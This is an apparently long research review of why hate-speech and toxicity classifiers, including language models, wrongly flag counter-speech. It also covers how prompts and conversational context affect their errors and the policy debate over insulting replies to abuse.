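Perspective almost never wrongly flagged a sentence because of a swear word, and seldom did so because a neutral sentence named a group. It made the most errors when a group's name appeared with a hostile phrase, regardless of how the rest of the sentence used that phrase. It also flagged nearly half of the positive statements about a group.

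Training labels may contribute to this confusion. Gligorić and colleagues give an example of a labelling question that asks whether a text contains rude or hateful language. A reply that quotes hateful language does contain it, so a labeller who takes the question literally will mark the reply as abuse.

The 314 replies make up about 8% of HateCheck's 3,728 sentences, so a classifier could wrongly flag all of them and still score nearly 92% overall. A high score on the replies can also be misleading if the classifier rarely flags hate. SiftNinja, a commercial filter from Two Hat, let through about 79% of the replies, but it also let through every sentence of the type "Immigrants are disgusting".

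HateCheck does not show how often Perspective flagged real counter-speech. The researchers made sure that the replies referred to hate, whereas many real replies argue against abuse without repeating it. They also generated most of the 314 sentences by inserting the names of seven groups into templates, so many are near-duplicates.

### Language models on functional tests

Small language models struggled with quoted hate even when their prompts defined hate speech. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, ran HateCheck on three open models, using various definitions. The models had the most trouble with replies that condemn hate. Even Meta's Llama 3 8B, the best of the three on HateCheck overall, misclassified 94% of such replies. Perspective had misclassified 84% of the replies that quote hate and 82% of those that refer to it.

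More detailed definitions often increased wrong flags on harmless sentences that resemble hate. But Mistral 7B, another of the three models, wrongly flagged 23% of those sentences, down from 35%, when its prompt included an explicit exception for attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. It also missed more of the hate with disguised spellings, 29% compared with 21%. The exception did not cover quoting hate to condemn it, so the experiment does not show how much an exception for such quotation would help.

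A more recent study, *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), included larger models. It adapted HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with native speakers checking the sentences. It tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek, on this set and on a companion set in Malay, Mandarin, Singlish and Tamil. As a group, the models scored lowest on the two tests of counter-speech.

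The researchers then trained the open models further on labelled posts, mostly from social media. Scores on counter-speech rose in several languages but often stayed below chance. Ng and colleagues suggest that the training posts contained plenty of open hate and too little counter-speech.

The trained models did better on a second set of test sentences, which a language model had written in a more colloquial style. They scored between 0.7 and 0.9 out of 1 on counter-speech and implied hate, while untrained models often scored below 0.5. But native speakers who checked samples in the four main languages found that between 30% and 53% of these sentences did not match the ability they were meant to test. So the lower scores on the translated sentences are better evidence.

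These results describe a tendency across models, and the strongest may have handled counter-speech better than the rest. Among the models without extra training, OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score on the translated sentences in all eight languages, but counter-speech is too small a part of the test for that score to show whether o3 handled it better. Even o3 is well behind the leading models of late 2026.

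### Replies written by people

Gligorić and colleagues tested classifiers on replies to specific hateful or false statements. Experts wrote the replies to the hateful statements. The false statements were about COVID-19 vaccines, and the replies to them came partly from social media and partly from recruited participants.

The researchers gave a language model two tasks. In the use-mention task, they provided descriptions of use and mention and asked which one applied to a text. In the detection task, they asked whether a text was hateful, or whether it was misinformation, without bringing up the distinction. Their prompt described hateful content as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate", the same wording OpenAI uses for its moderation service. The prompt included no instructions for texts that report someone else's hate.

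A perfect system would flag all of the original statements and none of the replies. On hate, the results were as follows.

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (trained on the ToxiGen dataset) | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
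| Perspective, insult | 4.4% | 61.1% |

The percentages imply a sample of about 90 replies, of which GPT-4 flagged eight and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 18. With so few replies, the margins of error are wide, at 5 percentage points either way for GPT-4 and 7.5 for Perspective. Perspective's 20% flag rate is still far below its 84% on HateCheck, probably because experts often argue against a hateful claim without repeating all of it.

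GPT-4 caught more hate than Perspective's toxicity score while flagging fewer replies. HateBERT did worse than the toxicity score on both measures. Perspective's insult score flagged the fewest replies but missed most of the hate, much of which is not phrased as an insult.

On misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.2% of the replies and missed 8.0% of the false statements. A classifier trained to detect fake news barely distinguished the two, flagging 98% of the replies and 95% of the false statements.

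### How far confusing use with mention explains the errors

In the use-mention task, GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation as use. In the detection task, with both subjects combined, it flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified as use, compared with 4.5% of those it had correctly classified as mention. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 28.3% and 14.4%.

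The evidence is weaker for replies to hate alone. GPT-4 flagged 12.5% of those it had mistaken for use and 6.9% of the others. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The combined result therefore comes mostly from the replies to misinformation.

A correlation also does not show that one error causes the other, since an ambiguous reply could cause both. GPT-3.5 misclassified only 6.8% of the replies to hate speech as use, far fewer than GPT-4 did, yet it flagged more of them as hateful. Failing the use-mention task is a warning sign that a model will flag a reply, but it does not fully explain why.

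The group a reply defends may also affect whether it is flagged. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies to hate against Jewish people, 4.8% of those to hate against Muslims and 0.8% of those to hate against migrants. GPT-3.5 flagged 14.2%, 6.8% and 0.4%, respectively. It also detected 98% of the hateful statements about Jewish people, 86% of those about Muslims and 54% of those about migrants, so it flagged texts about Jewish people more readily whether they were hateful or not.

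GPT-3.5 largely avoided that trade-off for disabled people, detecting 96% of the hate against them and flagging only 4% of the replies defending them. But some of these samples are tiny. That 4% could be one reply out of 25, and the figure for people of colour, 9.1% for both models, could be one out of 11.

Quotation marks did not seem to keep replies from being flagged, even though a human reader can see from them that the words are someone else's. Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 flagged two of the seven with quotation marks and six of the 83 without. Among replies to misinformation, it flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without, though only about 20 replies had them. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. If so, the quoted words may have caused the flags, rather than the punctuation.

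### Forceful replies that fared better

Gligorić and colleagues found signs that forceful replies to misinformation are flagged less often than milder ones, which suggests that classifiers don't simply react to hostile wording. They compared the words in the replies that each model flagged with those in the replies it passed. For GPT-4, "lies", "lying", "fake" and "misleading" were more common in the replies that passed. The flagged replies more often contained "vaccine", "mRNA" and "gene", which belong to the subject of the false claims. They also more often contained "please", perhaps because courtesy makes a writer's disagreement harder for a model to detect.

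The finding needs some caution because a formula in the preprint swaps the definitions of the two word lists, which would reverse the result. The formula is probably the mistake, since the prose and the caption agree with each other. The pattern is not entirely consistent, because "wrong" and "misinformation" were also more common in the flagged replies.

A simpler explanation than forcefulness may be that some replies passed because they did not repeat the claims they criticized. For GPT-3.5, "media" and "journalism" were among the words more common in the replies that passed. A reply that only calls a report fake news, for example, gives the classifier less to confuse with misinformation.

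The result may not carry over to harassment. The word "lies" is good evidence that a writer rejects a claim, so it helps a classifier decide whether she is spreading that claim. But "you are lying" counts against her when the classifier has to decide whether she is abusing someone.

### Asking about use or mention first

Gligorić and colleagues tried three changes to the detection prompt. The first added five examples, three hateful and two replying to hate. The second added an instruction that a text is not hateful if it quotes, refers to or paraphrases hate speech to counter it. The third combined examples with definitions and instructions, and told the model to think step by step. Its examples showed the model how to decide first whether a text uses or mentions hateful language, and then whether the text is hateful.

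On replies to hate, the examples alone cut GPT-4's wrong flags from 8.9% to 5.0%, and the instruction alone cut them to 5.4%. The step-by-step prompt cut them to 1.6%, but detection of real hate fell from 80.0% to 77.6%. That loss is small compared with the benefit of removing more than four-fifths of the wrong flags, but its size is uncertain because the published changes would fit a loss of just two detected statements out of 67.

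The step-by-step approach also worked for GPT-4 on misinformation, where wrong flags fell from 10.2% to 4.2% and detection from 92.0% to 89.6%. With GPT-3.5, wrong flags on misinformation fell by 73%, but detection fell by 27%, a much larger loss than GPT-4's. A platform would therefore have to test such a prompt on the model it uses.

The examples may also have made the task look easier than it is. Both replies in the prompt condemn the hate outright, one by saying such discrimination has no place in the world. Real counter-speech is often less explicit. One reply in the dataset only asks what the other person means by a phrase and says the writer has seen nothing of the kind.

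*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It examined a related problem, reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. These speakers use the word themselves rather than quoting or discussing it, but the researchers tried a similar remedy, adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory usage to the prompt. On 300 posts labelled by members of the communities concerned, the definitions improved the results of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat, another open model.

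The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the definition of reclaimed usage also appeared in explanations of why a post was derogatory. A moderator who reads that a text "mentions" hateful language should likewise not assume that the model has identified who is saying what, since it may only be repeating words from the prompt.

A model can also score better by becoming more lenient. Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language does not violate the policy, and its F1 score for recognising reclaimed usage rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for posts with reclaimed slurs and 0.06 for posts with derogatory ones, and the researchers concluded that it had not become better at telling the two apart. GPT-4's improvement on hate speech looks more substantial,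 because the step-by-step prompt removed 83% of the wrong flags and only 3% of the correct ones.

### Abuse disguised as quotation

Gligorić and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own remedy. If a system lets mentions of hate through, abusers can disguise their abuse as quotation. People can also harass those they disagree with and present it as counter-speech.

Their experiment could not measure this drawback. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 texts and found that every original statement used the hateful or false words and every reply mentioned them. With texts like these, a model could get every answer right by treating all mentions as harmless.

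Some mentions of abuse are harmful. "My uncle says immigrants are scum, and he is never wrong" attributes the words to someone else but endorses them. "I would never call you X" literally rejects the slur but may be a way of insulting the recipient with it. A moderator therefore has to consider both whether the writer is mentioning the abuse and whether she sincerely rejects it.

The step-by-step prompt is ambiguous on this point. It calls a text hateful when hateful language is "actively used, and not mentioned", which would clear the message about the uncle. But it then exempts only texts that are "debunking" hate, so the message would not qualify.

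Even careful researchers can misjudge whether a writer endorses what she reports. In a published table, Gligorić and colleagues list a post about a South African judge who called the vaccine satanic as an example of spreading misinformation. The post goes on to call such ideas delusions, so it seems to reject the claim. A model that correctly left this post unflagged would have been scored as wrong.

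People disagree about whether it is acceptable to repeat a slur even to condemn it. A forum can reasonably ban a slur outright, since a writer can report the abuse without spelling out the word. Under that rule, a flag on "Someone just told her 'Go home, X'" would be correct, but it would still be wrong to record the reply as hate speech or harassment. The moderator could ask its author to mask the slur and leave the rest.

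## When counter-speech is itself abusive

Some replies to abuse quote none of it but still get high scores because they are themselves insults or threats. Whether a flag on such a reply is a false positive depends on the platform's rule, and people disagree about what that rule should be.

### From correction to pile-on

Suppose that a member of the researchers' forum posts "Go home, X" and others respond to him.

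| Type of response | Example |
|---|---|
| Correction | "She was born here." |
| Condemnation of the conduct | "That was a racist thing to say. Delete it." |
| Insult | "You're a moron." |
| Threat | "Say that again and I'll break your arm." |
| Pile-on | Two hundred people send him "You're a moron" in one evening. |

The dispute is mostly about insults, because under any sensible harassment rule, flagging the correction or the condemnation is a false positive and flagging the threat is correct.

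Condemnation can be hard to tell from insult, just as criticism of a paper can be hard to tell from an attack on its author. In *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018) collected comments on hateful YouTube videos. One commenter listed biblical rules that a pastor ignored while condemning gay people, then called him a hypocrite in capital letters. "Hypocrite" describes the pastor himself, but the list gives him specific charges to answer, which calling him a "moron" would not.

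Legitimate counter-speech can also resemble a threat. Another commenter wrote that a preacher who had told people to beat gay children should be arrested. Mathew and colleagues classify this as a warning of consequences. The commenter called for a lawful penalty, whereas someone who makes a threat announces harm he means to do himself.

Much of the harm in a pile-on comes from the number of senders. In *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement*, Marwick (2021) describes how a member of a community accuses someone of violating its norms, other members send them harassing messages, and the accused often responds by self-censoring. According to a summary with the same title by Marwick's research centre, CITAP, this happens in all kinds of communities, from partisan groups to fandoms, and participants believe that the target's actions justify their own. Each participant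 may have sent only one mild insult, so a program that scores messages separately would miss the pile-on.

### How hostile real counter-speech is

Counter-speech is often hostile. Mathew and colleagues had students label 13,924 comments on videos that attacked Jews, Black people or LGBT people. About half the comments, 6,898, opposed the hatred in the video. The students sorted these into eight types, and a comment could have more than one. Hostile language was the most common type, appearing in 2,741 comments, or about 40% of the counter-speech. Denouncing the speech as hateful was next, with 1,331. These comments addressed the person in the video, who might never read them, so people may have been ruder than they would be in a conversation.

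In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) measured the toxicity of counter-speech on Reddit in replies to people who used hate speech in their first comment in one of 104 hate forums. A version of Meta's Llama 3.3 labelled each reply as hate speech, counter-speech or neither, with instructions that counter-speech could be hostile or contain insults. The researchers ran the model five times on each reply and accepted a label that it gave at least four times. They checked 100 of the replies labelled as counter-speech and found that 81 were correct.

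The researchers then scored the replies with Perspective. On average, counter-speech scored lower than hate speech but 88% higher than the other replies in the hate forums and 330% higher than replies in 104 ordinary forums of similar size and activity.

Hickey and colleagues suspected that quotation might explain the high scores, since classifiers often score text that mentions abuse as if it were abusive. When they deleted all block quotations from the counter-speech, replaced common slurs with the word "person" and scored it again, the averages barely changed.

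Mentions of abusive language therefore cannot explain every high score, though the check did not remove every kind. It left in quotations within sentences and paraphrases such as "stop calling immigrants disgusting", a type of statement that Perspective had usually flagged in HateCheck. Hickey and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may also have scored some dialects too high. In addition, an average score does not show how many replies would have crossed a threshold.

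The examples they published suggest that plain rudeness is part of the explanation. One reply was "ok incel", and another began "You're a dipshit". Both are rude, so a high toxicity score would be accurate for either. A flag would be wrong only if the platform's rule allowed people to insult those who post hate. A study that counted every flag on real counter-speech as a false positive would therefore overstate the classifiers' error rate. This problem is smaller in the test by Gligorić and colleagues, in which experts wrote the replies to hate.

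### Intensity, specificity and persistence

In the summer of 2021, students were arguing about vaccine mandates on Patio, a group-chat network. Some who had posted misinformation or doubts about vaccines reported their critics for bullying. In *Backlash or Bullying?* (2022), Foley and Gurakar, who both worked for the company, proposed a test with three criteria for telling harassment from social sanction, their term for expressing disapproval of someone's conduct.

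| Criterion | What it measures | Least serious example | Most serious example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How grave the comment is for the target's life or health | Saying that anti-vaxxers "deserve whatever is coming for them" | "I'm going to break every anti-vaxxer's arm at school" |
| Specificity | How easily readers can identify the target, and how large the intended audience is | "Anti-vaxxers are a huge threat to society." | Naming an unvaccinated student and his dormitory, and telling others to stay away |
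| Persistence | How often the comments target the person or group | Once | Several times a day |

Moderators weigh the criteria without a formula. A single comment of medium intensity may justify action if it singles out one person, while a mild comment about a large group would have to recur often. Foley and Gurakar set the lowest threshold for removal for specificity, because singling out a person isolates them and makes it easier for others to harm them. They also insist that people who spread misinformation should still be protected from harassment.

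The researchers tested the framework on 21 volunteers from their professional and social networks. Twelve read Patio's community guidelines, which ban bullying and harassment without defining them, and nine read the new framework. All 21 then looked for violations in two real conversations of about 20 messages each. In one, students had called a conspiracy theory about vaccines dangerous to public health, and Patio's staff had found no violation. In the other, a student had said that violence against unvaccinated people was appropriate, and the staff had removed the message.

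The framework worked well on the conversation that contained no violation. None of the nine volunteers who had read the framework reported a violation, while those who had read the guidelines reported 1.7 on average.

The framework's effect on the call for violence is less clear. Foley and Gurakar report that 90% of the framework group recommended removing that message, compared with 77% of the guidelines group. But these figures do not fit their published averages and standard deviations, which imply that three of the nine framework readers and three of the 12 guidelines readers reported no violation in that conversation. At most 67% of the framework group and 75% of the guidelines group could therefore have picked out the message. The framework may simply have made the volunteers more lenient, and Foley and Gurakar attribute its benefits to a "predisposition towards under-moderation".

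The company's staff also decided which answers were correct, so the experiment shows how well the framework conveyed their view of harassment to a few volunteers, not whether that view is right.

### Repeated criticism of one colleague

A statistician who posts a critique of every paper a colleague has published in the past three years would rate high on persistence and as high as possible on specificity, because criticism of a paper identifies its author. Her intensity would be close to zero, since her comments do not concern his life or health. But the framework allows moderators to remove repeated comments even if they are low in intensity and only medium in specificity, so a moderator who followed it literally could remove her critiques.

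Treating repeated criticism of one person as harassment just because it is repeated would be a serious error. If a scholar makes the same mistake in ten papers, all ten need correcting, so the number of critiques depends on how often he publishes. Likewise, when someone answers every racist post by one member of a forum, the number of replies depends on how often that member posts.

The framework fails here because it doesn't distinguish comments about the work from comments about the person. Moderators could fix this by assessing persistence only from comments that go beyond the work. A critique of a colleague's new paper would not count, but posting the same complaint under his family photographs or urging followers to write to him would. Wikipedia's harassment policy avoids the problem differently, by requiring the repeated behaviour to be offensive.

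A harder case is a critic who keeps repeating an objection to a paper after the author has answered it. She may think the answer inadequate, and scholarly disputes often last for years. A moderator could reasonably ask whether she is still adding to the argument and whether she is raising her objection where people discuss the paper.

### The case for one rule

One view is that a platform should apply the same conduct rules to everyone, whatever cause they support. Counter-speech can be partisan, and both sides of a political argument may believe they are answering abuse. If moderators excused insults in a good cause, they would have to decide which causes are good. People who join the pile-ons Marwick describes would also be excused by their own account, since they believe their targets deserve it.

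People's sense of what someone deserves is a poor guide to how much abuse is acceptable. In *When Online Harassment Is Perceived as Justified* (2018), Blackwell, Chen and colleagues showed 160 people a tweet in which one woman insulted another and told her to kill herself. Participants who had learned that the target had stolen money from an elderly couple considered the tweet more deserved and justified, but not more appropriate, than the other participants did. The amount stolen, $100 or $10,000, made no significant difference, so the participants were not matching the punishment to the offence.

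In a second experiment, with 432 people, participants who saw the tweet followed by five replies supporting it and one objecting to it considered the abuse less deserved and less justified than did those who saw the tweet alone. The effect was small, but it suggests that counter-speech can also protect people who have done wrong. Neither experiment involved someone answering her own abuser, the case where an exception would be easiest to defend.

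Supporters of a single rule can also argue that insults add little to counter-speech. Hickey and colleagues found that newcomers who received counter-speech were about 2 percentage points less likely to post elsewhere in the hate forum than similar newcomers who received no reply. They found no clear evidence that toxic replies deterred newcomers more, although one additional analysis suggested this. Toxic replies were also more likely to draw toxic responses. A rule against insults might therefore make discussions calmer without making counter-speech much less effective.

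The main objection is that a rule about tone affects people unequally. Someone who starts an exchange can choose his words calmly and express contempt for a group without swearing, but the person he has demeaned has to answer while angry. If a classifier detects insults better than politely worded hate, it will flag the angry reply and not the message that provoked it.

People who receive more abuse have more occasions to break the rule. A woman who gets 200 abusive messages a year and swears back at 5% of them will have ten violations. A man who gets two and swears back at both will have only two violations, although he shows far less restraint.

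A uniform rule can also ignore what provoked an insult. In 2021, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a Facebook comment that Meta had removed as bullying. The user had called someone a "cowardly bot" for insulting protesters in Russia. According to Meta's account in *notifying users*, the Board agreed that the removal followed the rules but found that the rules didn't account for the wider context and restricted expression disproportionately.

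### The case for more room

The opposing view is that people who answer abuse should have more latitude than those who start it. Its strongest version concerns members of oppressed groups. Lepoutre's *Hateful Counterspeech* (2022) examines the arguments for it through an extreme example, sermons in which Louis Farrakhan, leader of the Nation of Islam, called white people devils.

One argument is that words do more harm when society backs them up. A racial slur against Black people evokes a long history of discrimination, while an insult to white people has no comparable history behind it. Harm also accumulates, because someone who meets contempt every day has more reason to take the next insult as society's view rather than one stranger's. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda concluded in 1989 that the law should permit even hateful verbal attacks on members of dominant groups by those groups'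 victims.

Lepoutre accepts that the two kinds of speech differ morally but rejects Matsuda's conclusion. Speech that portrays a group as evil or subhuman can provoke violence against its members, which is a serious harm whichever group they belong to. Such speech may be even more dangerous when its listeners are oppressed, if they want revenge and feel they have little to lose. He concludes that laws covering several harms, including violence, should protect every group. A narrower law, such as one against speech that contributes to systemic discrimination, could reasonably protect only vulnerable groups.

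This argument is about speech that demeans whole groups. A reply such as "ok incel" targets one person for something he has just written, so it is easier to excuse than a sermon about white devils. Excusing it would require only evidence that he had abused someone first, not a theory of which groups hold power.

That evidence can be hard to get. Moderators would have to establish who started a quarrel that may have begun on another platform, and a harasser could provoke someone in private and then report the person's public reply. Moderators would also have to decide whether the exception covered only the target of the abuse or any bystander who joined in. If it covered bystanders, it could excuse a pile-on. Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023) also point out in *Counterspeech* that even well-meant counter-speech can easily misfire or backfire.

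The case for leniency is strongest when someone who has just been abused responds with a single insult. The insult does little harm, and the abuser could have avoided it. Provocation is a much weaker excuse for a threat, and it does not justify a pile-on, where the punishment grows with the size of the crowd rather than the severity of the offence.

### What platforms' rules allow

TikTok's rule supports treating abusive counter-speech like other harassment. The company bans "retaliatory harassment (but excludes non-harassing counterspeech)", according to a removal notice of 18 May 2026 in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026). The exemption is essentially the same as in 2023. *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to TikTok's rules, records that the company later announced new guidelines for 24 September 2026, so the wording may have changed since.

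The exemption covers only counter-speech that does not harass anyone, which a ban on harassment already allows. At most, moderators can take it as a reminder that replying to abuse is not in itself suspicious. The rule also forbids language that "humiliates" anyone, so a moderator could remove "You're a moron" even if it was a reply to a racist slur.

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy lets people share bullying to condemn it if that purpose is clear. This exception protects someone who quotes abuse but not someone who answers it with an insult. Meta gives private individuals more protection than public figures, who include anyone with more than a million followers. It might therefore allow an insult aimed at a popular broadcaster that it would remove if aimed at an ordinary commenter, whether or not either had abused anyone.

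## What a single message does not show: conversation, relationship and intent

Exceptions for counter-speech depend on what a message answers and why its author wrote it, and a classifier that receives only the message may lack both pieces of information. The following four settings for the sentence "You should be ashamed of this" illustrate the problem.

| Setting | Probable label | Facts that decide it |
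|---|---|---|
| Reply to "Say that again and I'll break your arm" | Counter-speech | The message it answers |
| Review of a book, addressed to the author | Harsh criticism | What "this" refers to |
| First message to a stranger, under her wedding photograph | Rude, perhaps a personal attack | What "this" refers to, and whether the sender has written before |
| Fiftieth message to the same person | Harassment | The earlier messages, and whether she has asked him to stop |

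A program that receives only these six words has to give them the same score every time, no matter how many single sentences it was trained on. If that score is above the threshold, the program wrongly flags the reply and the review, and if it is below, the program misses the harassment.

The platform usually has the deciding facts, since it knows which message replies to which and how often one account has written to another. But *Context Matters* (2025), a paper on abuse in replies, notes that detection typically means judging a single post. The people who label training data often see only the post, too. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media*, reviewed 42 datasets of abusive content and found that 15 gave annotators the surrounding conversation or details about the user or post. In the 168 papers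 on detection methods they also reviewed, the most common addition to the text was information about the user, which only 16 of the methods used.

### The argument from intent

Wang and colleagues think this gap helps to explain why moderation systems fail so often. Their argument has three steps:

1. Under most platform policies and legal definitions, whether content is abusive depends on someone's state of mind, usually the speaker's.
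2. Programs that process only the content cannot reliably determine that state of mind.
3. Such programs will therefore flag legitimate messages and miss abusive ones.

The claim about policies is only partly true. One rule they quote, Twitter's description of hateful entities as those that "systematically and intentionally" promote hateful conduct, applies to organisations, not single posts. Another, TikTok's, describes hate speech as content that "intends to or does attack" people because of protected attributes, so an attack can break the rule whatever its author intended. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act covers people who ought to know that their conduct amounts to harassment, even if they do not. The usual definition of toxicity depends on how readers are likely to react.

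Such rules have a good justification. Fifty messages can frighten the recipient even if the sender believes he is being friendly, and a rule that required malice would not protect her. Wang and colleagues acknowledge approaches that judge harm instead of intent, and say they do not want to replace them.

Intent matters more for exceptions. Instagram's rules, as Wang and colleagues quote them, may allow users to share hate speech to challenge it, but ask them to "express your intent clearly". The moderator needs evidence of the user's purpose, so a user who means well but doesn't show it may lose the protection. This narrower argument about evidence is enough for counter-speech. It has less force for harsh criticism, because a spiteful reviewer can still be right that a study has no control group.

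The claim that text does not reveal intent also needs better evidence than some of the usual examples. Wang and colleagues point out that ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier, flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. Most people would recognise the exaggeration without any context, so the error shows a weakness in the model rather than a lack of information.

Cases in which people cannot tell are more persuasive. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators initially agreed unanimously on the toxicity of only 66% of speech samples. They could not tell whether one obscene form of address was a joke, and they had persistent trouble separating abuse from quotation. After long discussion they agreed on all but one sample, but their agreement does not establish what the speakers meant.

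The conclusion holds for any message whose correct label changes with its context. The number of resulting errors depends on how common such messages are.

### How often context changes people's labels

Several research teams have had people label the same messages with and without the messages that came before them. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues used comments from Wikipedia's talk pages (*Toxicity Detection*, 2020), and Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues used comments from news sites (*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, 2021). Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli used tweets (*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, 2021). Yu, Blanco and Hong used Reddit (*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, 2022), and Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak used YouTube (*Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, 2022).

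| Study | Messages | Labels that changed | Effect of context on perceived abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 | 5.2% | Higher: from 4.4% of comments to 6.4% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 | 5.3% | Lower: scores fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 | At least 8% | Lower: from 18% of tweets to 10% |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 | 38.3% | Changes in both directions |
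| Ljubešić and colleagues | 10,759 | Not reported as a single figure | Slightly higher: from 26% of comments to 28% |

The Reddit figure is much higher partly because Yu and colleagues searched for conversations containing hate words and asked annotators to choose between hate, counter-speech and neutral. They also used different annotators for the two rounds, so some labels would have changed anyway. An ordinary forum would probably have far fewer context-dependent messages.

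But the Reddit study is the most informative about counter-speech. One group of annotators saw each comment with the comment before it (the parent), and another group saw it alone. Of the comments that the first group labelled counter-speech, the second group had labelled 18.7% as hate, 55.1% as neutral and only 26.2% as counter-speech. (Yu and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the labels given without context, but each row of their table adds up to 100% for a label given with context.) For example, "You're a sick person" looked like hate on its own but like counter-speech after a crude sexual insult. A classifier that perfectly imitated annotators who saw single messages would therefore flag nearly a fifth of this counter-speech as hate.

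Context can also reveal abuse. "A brick is more effective" seemed neutral to annotators until they saw that it was a reply to someone who wished to hit a woman in the face with a chair.

The studies differ on which effect is more common. In Menini and colleagues' tweets, context often showed that swearing was friendly. One user joked about making an angry, obscene phone call, and another replied in similar language that he was hanging up. The correlation between the labels and the presence of swear words was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. On YouTube, the video and the thread sometimes gave an innocent remark a violent meaning. Annotators accepted a comment about disinfecting "the room with a bomb" until they saw it under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress.

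Ljubešić and colleagues had the best-controlled design. The same ten trained annotators worked in both rounds, and nobody labelled the same comment twice. Median agreement, on a scale like Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.582 to 0.617. The gain was larger for replies (from 0.548 to 0.600) than for the comments that started an exchange. Xenos and colleagues had less control because their labels without context came from an earlier project with different annotators. That difference may explain part of the fall in toxicity.

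Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels are more accurate, since a hostile thread could mislead all the annotators in the same way. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), a re-examination of labelled tweets, found that context had changed about 12% of the labels. But some of the changes were mistakes, including some where the tone of earlier tweets had probably misled the annotators.

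### Whether classifiers make use of context

Classifiers have gained less from context than people have. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving a classifier the parent comment and found no consistent improvement. When they gave Perspective the parent and the reply as one text, the chance that it would score a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one rose from 79% to 82%, but they could not rule out that the increase was due to chance.

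Such averages can hide a benefit from context. If only one label in 20 depends on context, a classifier could do much better on those messages while its overall score barely changed. Xenos and colleagues found that including the parent comment reduced Perspective's error on comments that people had judged differently in context, but had no visible effect across all comments. An overall null result is therefore weak evidence about whether context helps classify counter-speech.

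On the Reddit comments, where context mattered more often, Yu and colleagues trained one model on replies alone and another on replies with their parent comments. Adding the parent comments raised the F1 score from 0.58 to 0.61 overall and from 0.38 to 0.44 for counter-speech. About a quarter of the errors this corrected involved negation, as in "I don't see sexism as a joke". In their survey, Bonaldi and colleagues also report that classifiers miss less counter-speech when the input includes the hateful message. But 0.44 is still a poor score, and extra data and training on a related task raised it only to 0.53.

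Menini and colleagues tested models on single tweets and on tweets shown with one preceding tweet, using different labels for each version. Their best model's F1 score fell from 0.893 without context to 0.766 with it. Annotators who labelled tweets without context tended to call swearing abusive, which is easy for a model to learn, but with context they often did not. The lower score shows that the realistic task, with labels made in context, is harder, not that seeing the earlier tweet made the model worse at it.

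A newer comparison found little overall benefit from adding the parent comment. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained four models on English and Danish comments to recognise hateful speech, constructive speech and agreement with the parent. Adding the parent comment raised the best model's average F1 score from 81.6% to 82.0%, but lowered another's by 2.0 points. A third model improved slightly on average while its F1 score for hateful comments dropped from 0.55 to 0.37, so a platform that looked only at the average could have adopted a worse hate detector. These results fit the review in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which cites earlier gains of 2 to 6 points but also finds that adding generic context often makes little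 difference or lowers performance.

### Language models that read the conversation

Large language models can read a whole discussion. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a model labelled entire conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, with encouraging results. An annotator found seven errors among 200 conversations the model had labelled toxic and four among 4,800 it had labelled non-toxic. Most of the seven wrongly flagged conversations involved people dismissing suggestions or complaining about an unresolved bug. ToxiShield, a separate detector built on BERT, often flagged isolated frustration or negative wording regardless of the rest of the discussion.

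These figures do not show how much the context helped, because the same model did not also label the comments one by one. The annotator checked the model's label instead of choosing one independently, which could have encouraged agreement. A label for a whole conversation also does not identify who was abusive. If one programmer insults another and she tells him to stop, a "toxic" label may fit the thread but not her reply.

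Results for single comments are more worrying. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models' labels with those of human raters on news comments. Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word, but 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. All seven language models in the study over-flagged comments containing "you".

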